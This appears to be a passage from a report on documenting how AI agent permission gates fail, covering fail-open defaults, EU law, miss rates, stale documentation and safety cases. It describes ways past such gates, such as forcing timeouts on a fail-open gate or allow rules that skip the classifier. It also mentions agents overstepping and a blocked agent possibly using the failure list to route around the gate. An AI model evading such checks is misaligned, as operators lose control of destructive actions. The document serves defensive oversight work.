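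Acteon recommends watching errors before denials, because the share of denials may stay flat or even fall during an attack that forces timeouts on a gate that fails open. Its suggested alert goes off when errors average more than 0.1 per second over five minutes, or about 30 errors in total. That threshold suits a busy gateway, but an agent that proposes 100 actions an hour could never trigger it, even if every check failed. An operator with so little traffic should set the alert to go off at the first few errors.

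Acteon's documentation also covers defaults well. Versions up to 0.1.x failed open by default, and later versions fail closed. The documentation explains the change, shows how to keep the old behaviour and recommends that operators who fail open add a comment saying why. Without that comment, the next administrator can't tell whether the setting was deliberate.

| Field | Claude Code | DefenseClaw | Acteon | AegisAgent |
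|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator sees | Exact messages | Exact message for outages that block; log file for unusable answers | Three counters; reason text for blocks | Reason text or error code for most conditions |
| Time unnoticed | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but suggests an alert | Not stated |
| Setting and default | Yes | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| Remaining risk | Explained for allow rules | Briefly, for outages | Explained for failing open | Little beyond slower detection of incidents |
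| Countermeasure | Yes | Recommended settings for five kinds of deployment | Alerts | None for most conditions |
| Evidence and version | Version numbers for many changes; test results in separate articles | Locations in the source code | Version before the default changed | Named tests for some rows |

All four describe conditions and results well. They are weakest on how long a fault can last unnoticed, partly because that depends on the operator's own routines. None gives a miss rate alongside its description of the settings. Anthropic publishes several miss rates, but an operator has to find them in articles about testing and work out which version of the classifier each rate applies to.

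### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act will legally require some developers to provide part of this information. High-risk AI systems must come with instructions for use, and the European Commission's *Article 13* sets out what those instructions must contain. The "provider", usually the developer, must supply them to the "deployer", roughly the operator.

The instructions must state the level of accuracy that the provider has tested and that deployers can expect, along with known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. They must also describe circumstances that could put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse. They must cover human oversight measures, maintenance and how often it is needed, and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret logs. An operator could fill in much of a failure-path entry from such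 instructions, but the article doesn't specifically require them to include the setting that controls a failure, its default or how long a fault can go unnoticed.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It lists "backup or fail-safe plans" as one way to achieve this resilience, but doesn't require them or specify whether a system should fail open or closed. Recital 75, an explanatory passage reproduced by DATUREX, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms for safely interrupting the system's operation. This suggests failing closed, although stopping isn't always safe, as in the earlier case of the stolen password.

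Both articles bind only providers of high-risk systems, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes for Article 15. A system can qualify as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, under the laws in the Act's Annex I, or if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III. The most likely route for an AI gate is an Annex III category that, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, covers safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supplies.

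A gate on an ordinary coding agent probably falls outside both routes, even if it protects a company's only copy of its invoices, but one that stops an agent from shutting down the pumps in a water network might fall within one. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, redefined "safety component" to include anything meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.

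The Omnibus also postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The duties apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

One of the amendments comes close to requiring a failure-path list. If a company turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must, where relevant, tell the company about "known limitations and failure modes". The provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use might be enough to do that.

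Another provision matters more for a company that buys a gate to protect a high-risk system. Under it, the system's provider and the gate's supplier must agree in writing what information the supplier will give, and the provider could ask for a list of failure paths. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. The European Union has made it possible to fine breaches of either provision.

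The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may cover gates that these rules don't, because it applies to hardware and software products generally. Its Annex II, in the unofficial copy at cyberresilienceact.eu, requires that users be told about known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, mandatory vulnerability reporting began on 11 September 2026 and the Act applies in full from 11 December 2027.

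### Models from older industries

Makers of safety-related control systems already exchange this kind of information. Under IEC 61508, the supplier of a component writes a safety manual for the engineers who build it into a larger system. For hardware, the manual lists the ways the component can fail and whether the component's diagnostics detect each one. It also gives estimated failure rates and any periodic tests the component needs.

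A failure-path list could use the same separation. Software can detect the timeout in Entry 1 and raise an alert immediately, but the faults in Entries 2 and 3 stay hidden until somebody looks for them. The failure rates are harder to copy, because those in a safety manual describe random hardware faults under stated conditions, while a gate's miss rate can change when users start writing vaguer requests.

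Medical device manufacturers follow ISO 14971, an international standard for managing risk. Even after a manufacturer has reduced a device's risks and judged the overall remaining risk acceptable, it must disclose significant remaining risks to users in the accompanying documents. The guidance published with the standard distinguishes this disclosure, which helps users decide whether to use the device, from safety instructions, which tell them how to avoid harm.

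Operators of AI gates need both instructions and disclosures. "Take away the agent's permission to delete billing buckets" is an instruction. "The gate missed 17% of 52 real cases" is a disclosure, which might persuade a company not to give the agent production credentials at all. A general warning that the gate can make mistakes gives operators neither a specific action to take nor enough information to decide what access the agent should have.

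### Does the list help attackers?

The main objection to publishing failure paths is that attackers can also read them and learn which actions skip the gate. For example, Acteon publicly explains that an attacker who can force the model to time out gets past a gate that fails open, and mentions some ways to cause the timeout.

However, secrecy has no benefit when the harm is accidental. An agent that misreads "clear out the storage we're not using" doesn't need a list of weaknesses to cause damage, but its operator needs to know about the risk to limit the agent's credentials. When attackers are involved, developers can publish the condition and the countermeasure but restrict the steps for reproducing the attack until a fix ships. Apollo Research and Anthropic handled the attacks on auto mode similarly.

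This compromise is weak when knowing the condition is enough to carry out the attack. Someone who knows that an allow rule skips the classifier, or that a gate approves whatever it can't check within a second, needs no further instructions. Leaving the condition out would keep it from attackers, but operators then couldn't tell whether they were exposed.

Restricting the steps until a fix ships also works only if a fix is coming. Developers can reduce the number of wrong verdicts but can't say when the errors will stop, so the steps would either stay restricted indefinitely or be published while the attack still worked. Even after a fix ships, operators who haven't updated remain exposed. Restricting the steps to customers doesn't help much if anyone can become a customer.

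Restricting attack details also prevents operators from testing a countermeasure against the attack. Developers can partly solve this by supplying a harmless test action that follows the same route, like Palo Alto Networks' test prompt, but that wouldn't show whether the gate recognises the real attack.

On balance, developers should publish conditions and countermeasures by default. Delay is reasonable when knowing the condition would be enough for an outsider to cause serious harm and operators could do nothing about it in the meantime. That should be rare, since operators can usually revoke the agent's credentials or turn it off. Any delay should have an end date, so that developers can't use it to avoid embarrassment.

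The operator's completed list is more sensitive than the developer's general one. It reveals which allow rules exist, when people check the logs and which countermeasures are missing, so it should stay inside the company. It should also stay out of any folder the agent can read, because an agent whose task is blocked might use the list to find another way to finish it.

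## How can the documentation be kept honest?

A failure-path list can be accurate when written and wrong a month later. An update may change what the gate does, or the screen may show a state the software isn't in. People may repeat a miss rate without its sample size. Readers may assume that a condition missing from the list is safe, when nobody has tested it.

### When an update changes the gate

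In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code terminates an unattended run when the classifier has blocked too many actions. By 23 September, according to Anthropic's permission page, Claude Code only blocked the action and let the run continue. An operator with an alert for terminated runs would no longer receive it.

The reuse of network verdicts described earlier has changed too. By 24 November, Anthropic described a method in which the agent names the servers a command needs, the classifier reviews them together with the command, and an approval covers only that command. The "Recently denied" list had also become "Recently blocked", so an operator's instructions could send people to a tab that no longer exists.

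Anthropic gives version numbers for many such changes but later removes some of those numbers. In September it warned that before version 2.1.200, the classifier also trusted code repositories that the agent had connected during the session. The November page describes only the stricter rule. A developer still on version 2.1.199 would read there about a protection they don't have, so operators should save a copy of the documentation for each version they run.

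A version number doesn't fully determine the gate's behaviour either. Anthropic is gradually moving the check from users' machines to its own servers, and can also choose the classifier's model from the server. Two people with the same version may therefore have different gates, and a gate can change without an update. Each entry should record the version, the date of its last test and, if the operator can find out, where the check runs and which model it uses.

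Outdated documentation is common because it produces no error message. *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (Tan, Wagner and Treude, 2022) looked for names, such as those of functions, that stayed in a project's documentation after developers had deleted them from the code. Of the most popular projects on GitHub, 28.9% had at least one such name, and 82.3% had had one at some time, typically for years. The method can't detect a change in what a named command does, so it would have missed every change to Claude Code described above.

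Instruction files for coding agents have the same problem. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after being added. However, *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a census of popular public repositories in which developers had later edited four in five sets of instructions. Popular projects may get more attention, and an edit to one line doesn't mean anyone checked the rest. Both papers cite a search of 356 public repositories that found outdated references in 23.0% of them.

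Auto mode's classifier reads `CLAUDE.md`, so outdated instructions in that file can affect the gate directly. If the file still describes the old project's bucket as test data, that description may lead the classifier to allow the deletion.

Software can catch some of these errors. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a script that compares recent code changes with a map of which document covers which files, then warns the agent if someone changed the code but not the document. An operator could use a similar script for hooks and settings files. It wouldn't detect a change on Anthropic's servers, so the operator has to test the gate to find those changes.

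### One entry before and after an update

Operators can attach an automated fault test to each entry and hold back a release if the result doesn't match the entry. Suppose the company's list has an entry for an agent in auto mode that tries to delete the user's home directory. The company wrote the entry in September for version 2.1.261 and now wants to move to version 2.1.314. The company and its tests are invented, but the product's behaviour follows Anthropic's documentation.

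| Field | September, version 2.1.261 | November, version 2.1.314 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The classifier allows or blocks the command. | In a terminal, Claude Code asks the user and blocks the command if nobody answers within two minutes. Elsewhere it blocks the command. |
| What the operator sees | If the classifier blocks it, an item under "Recently denied" | A prompt with a countdown, or a denial |
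| Setting and default | None listed | `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_DANGEROUS_RM_TIMEOUT`, off by default. Setting it to `1` lets the classifier decide. |
| Remaining risk | The classifier wrongly allows the command. | The user approves it, or Claude Code doesn't recognise what it would delete. |
| Countermeasure | A tested backup | A tested backup |
| Evidence | Documentation of 23 September; our test on 25 September | Documentation of 24 November; our test on 26 November |

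The company runs its test on a disposable machine. With the old version, the classifier blocks the command. With the new one, nobody answers the prompt and Claude Code blocks the command after two minutes. The home directory survives both times, so a test that checked only for the directory would pass even though the entry is wrong. The test also has to check what made the decision, so that it fails on the new version, where the classifier returned no verdict. The company then delays the update until somebody has corrected the entry.

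The corrected entry changes what operators need to watch for. Under the old version, the main danger was a wrong verdict, but now a hurried user may approve the prompt. Anthropic also concedes that the new check can miss some commands, which one of the user's allow rules could then approve. The check may also stop legitimate work. It protects the working directory, so if an overnight job deletes and recreates that folder, the check will block the deletion.

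The tests themselves can stop working. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes Crewroom, Joshi's desktop program for running AI agents. One command takes about four minutes to compare the program's behaviour with recordings of earlier runs, and it fails if anything differs. Joshi checked whether the comparison would catch faults by planting small ones, such as changing a retry limit from four to three. If no test caught a fault, a scenario was missing. At one point the default test run covered only one of the program's two ways of running, and tests for the other failed without anyone noticing.

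Hassanzadeh Aliabadi used a similar method to test a monthly documentation audit by a language model. The test used a copy of the repository with 47 statements known to be out of date and 20 planted errors, such as wrong file paths. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi hid the planted changes from version control so that the model couldn't find them there. An operator who relies on such an audit should also plant a few errors in the failure-path list, because a clean result is weak evidence of accuracy if the audit missed them.

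The company should keep the September entry after the update because it still applies to anyone on the old version, and its main risk returns for anyone who sets the variable to `1`. The company can retire the entry once it has confirmed that nobody is in either group and the new test has passed. A developer's announcement of a fix isn't enough, since many of the fixes Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded didn't last.

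### When the screen is wrong

Claude Code users can follow a session running on their computer from a phone or browser. Anthropic says that before version 2.1.202, some of these remote sessions didn't report their permission mode, so the phone could show a mode the session wasn't in. Only the label was wrong, and approval prompts still followed the real mode.

A more serious mismatch remained in September. The session never reports `bypassPermissions` to the phone, so if someone at the computer switches from manual mode to bypass mode, the phone still shows manual mode. The prompts stop, and someone watching the phone could assume that no action needs approval.

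Joshi found a display fault that could hide a harmful action. When a user tried to stop a 30-second command after four seconds, Crewroom immediately reported that it had aborted the command. In all three tests, the command ran to the end anyway. If the command had been deleting the invoice bucket, the user would have believed they had stopped it in time. Crewroom also displayed a cutoff time for retries that was about five minutes later than the real one.

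Each entry's description of what the operator sees therefore needs its own test. Joshi's automated tests passed while the installed program was wrong, partly because none of them checked the line on the screen. An operator should test the installed program on every device people use to watch it and compare the display with an independent source, which for the deletion is the bucket.

### When a rate loses its details

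Repeating Anthropic's 17% miss rate as "auto mode misses 17% of dangerous actions" leaves out the size of the test, the source of its cases and the model behind the classifier. In August, Anthropic used the same number for a different finding, that testers *caught* about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session.

A published rate should include its numerator and denominator, the test set, the version, the date and who measured it. For August's main result, the entry would read: "Auto mode allowed 116 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands. Anthropic reported this in August 2026, using testers hired through an outside vendor. Anthropic did not state the classifier version." The entry should note the missing version because, without it, operators can't assume that the result applies to the version they run.

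Anthropic's March account and its August announcement show how two largely accurate descriptions of the same product can give very different impressions.

| | March 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Explain how auto mode works | Announce auto mode as the default |
| Result it emphasises | 17% of dangerous actions missed | 89% of dangerous commands caught |
| Comparison | No permission checks, or careful manual review | Paid testers, who caught 13.6% |
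| Test cases | 52 real cases of overstepping | 1,053 sessions, each with one planted command |
| False-alarm rate | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions | Not given |
| Classifier tested | Sonnet 4.6, no version number | Not given for this study |
| Reason for misses | Mistaken belief that the user had consented | Not given for this study |

In March, Anthropic called the 17% "the honest number", but it didn't give the number of misses or a margin of error. It also had no measurement of how often people miss dangerous actions.

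The August announcement fills that last gap and gives enough counts for readers to calculate the classifier's misses. The advice to review high-stakes changes yourself appears only near the end. The announcement doesn't mention March's miss rate or give the number of different dangerous commands in the study. If many testers saw the same command, the classifier's 1,053 verdicts include many near-repeats and are weaker evidence than the same number of verdicts on different commands.

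March's result converts to a catch rate of 83%, but the 89% in the other account doesn't show an improvement, because one test used an agent's real overstepping and the other used a planted command that is "clearly dangerous". Even if the cases had been alike, March's sample was too small to rule out chance. To measure progress, Anthropic would have to run the old and new classifiers on the same cases, as Apollo Research did with its attacks.

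Anthropic had a commercial reason to emphasise the 89%. The August announcement promotes auto mode to paying customers, and Anthropic reports that users at companies that adopted it produce about 25% more pull requests. A comparison with inattentive testers supports making auto mode the default, while a miss rate on its own might put customers off.

Still, Anthropic published both results, while many developers publish none. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 AI agents, found no published internal safety results for 25 of them. Disclosure can lose a supplier business, because a buyer who sees a 17% miss rate may choose a competitor that publishes no rate at all. Buyers can reduce this disincentive by asking every supplier for the same figures and treating a missing one as a bad result.

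### When nobody has tested a condition

Documentation also tends to leave out the parts of a system where gates often fail. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) found that most system cards, the documents in which developers describe an AI system and its risks, cover the model but omit the parts around it, such as logging, access controls and rate limits. Only a few record failures and fixes over time. A rate limit can leave a gate without a verdict, and even a thorough system card may omit that failure path.

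To avoid such omissions, the list should include every condition the operator has identified, even if nobody knows what happens in it. Each statement then gets one of these labels:

- **Tested:** a named test confirmed the statement on the version and date given.
- **Believed:** documentation or reasoning supports it, but no current test does.
- **Not tested:** the result is unknown, so operators should plan for the action to run.

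Joshi uses similar labels for 83 statements about how a program that runs agents should behave. Of these, 56 are "Tested", 12 "Believed" and 15 "Open". A single run can lower a label, but only a test in the permanent suite can raise one to "Tested", so one lucky run isn't enough. "Open" covers both unanswered questions and statements found to be false in Crewroom. A failure-path list should separate the two, because an operator can act on a known fault.

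Each statement in an entry should have its own label. Joshi grouped the 83 statements under 30 design decisions, and for 22 of those the main statement was labelled "Tested". When Joshi later checked Crewroom against a broader checklist, 8 of the 22 failed because some other part of the decision didn't hold. Similarly, an operator may have tested that a timeout blocks the deletion but only guessed how long the fault would go unnoticed.

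Labels also go out of date. Joshi acknowledges that no table links each "Tested" statement to its test and the date it last passed, so readers can't judge how old the evidence is. After an update, operators can lower every "tested" label to "believed" until its test passes again.

Every incident, including near misses that a backup or an alert colleague caught, should lead to a new or corrected entry. The operator shouldn't wait for the investigation to finish before updating the list. If a bucket disappears and no verdict is on record, the operator can note that the same day and mark the cause as unknown. Without that entry, other teams may keep running the same setup for weeks because their copy of the list shows no problem.

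### Outside review and safety cases

A developer can be frank about its own product. Joshi reports that Crewroom failed 14 of the checklist's 30 items, passed 11 and wasn't tested on 5. But Joshi also wrote the checklist and the scoring rule, and nobody else scored the results. An outside reviewer might have asked about something the checklist omits.

Third-party tests are still uncommon, or at least developers seldom publish them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found documented third-party testing for only three of its 30 agents: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Developers' own figures may also be a poor guide to how a product performs elsewhere. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and the performance models achieved in independent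 deployments.

The value of an outside review depends on who controls it. Trajectory Labs kept its attack scenarios secret from Anthropic, so Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier to them. But Anthropic commissioned the test and published the results itself, so readers can't tell whether it would have published bad results. A developer can remove that doubt by agreeing beforehand that the reviewers may publish whatever they find.

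For a modest outside review, an operator can ask a colleague from another team to repeat the tests using only the written entries. If the colleague can't reproduce a result, its label drops to "believed".

A safety case is a more formal way to present the evidence to a reviewer. It states a specific claim about the system, lists the evidence and gives the argument that connects them. For the invoice bucket, it might look like this:

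| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent can't delete the invoice bucket while the classifier is unavailable. |
| First argument | Claude Code blocks shell commands that need a verdict and don't get one. |
| Evidence | In 20 tests with delayed replies, no deletion ran. |
| Second argument | The agent's credentials don't permit the deletion. |
| Evidence | The storage provider refused a test deletion made with those credentials. |

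This layout makes two weaknesses in the first argument easy to see. The tests covered delays but not unreadable replies, and an allow rule could let the deletion run without a verdict. The second argument supports the claim whatever the gate does, so the company should rely mainly on it and repeat its test whenever somebody changes the agent's permissions.

A safety case can still mislead, because the people who write it usually know which conclusion they want and may collect only evidence that supports it. A reviewer can counter this by starting with the failure-path list and checking whether each entry would make the claim false. For example, an entry for a second set of credentials stored on the developer's computer would make the claim false if the agent could use them to delete the bucket.
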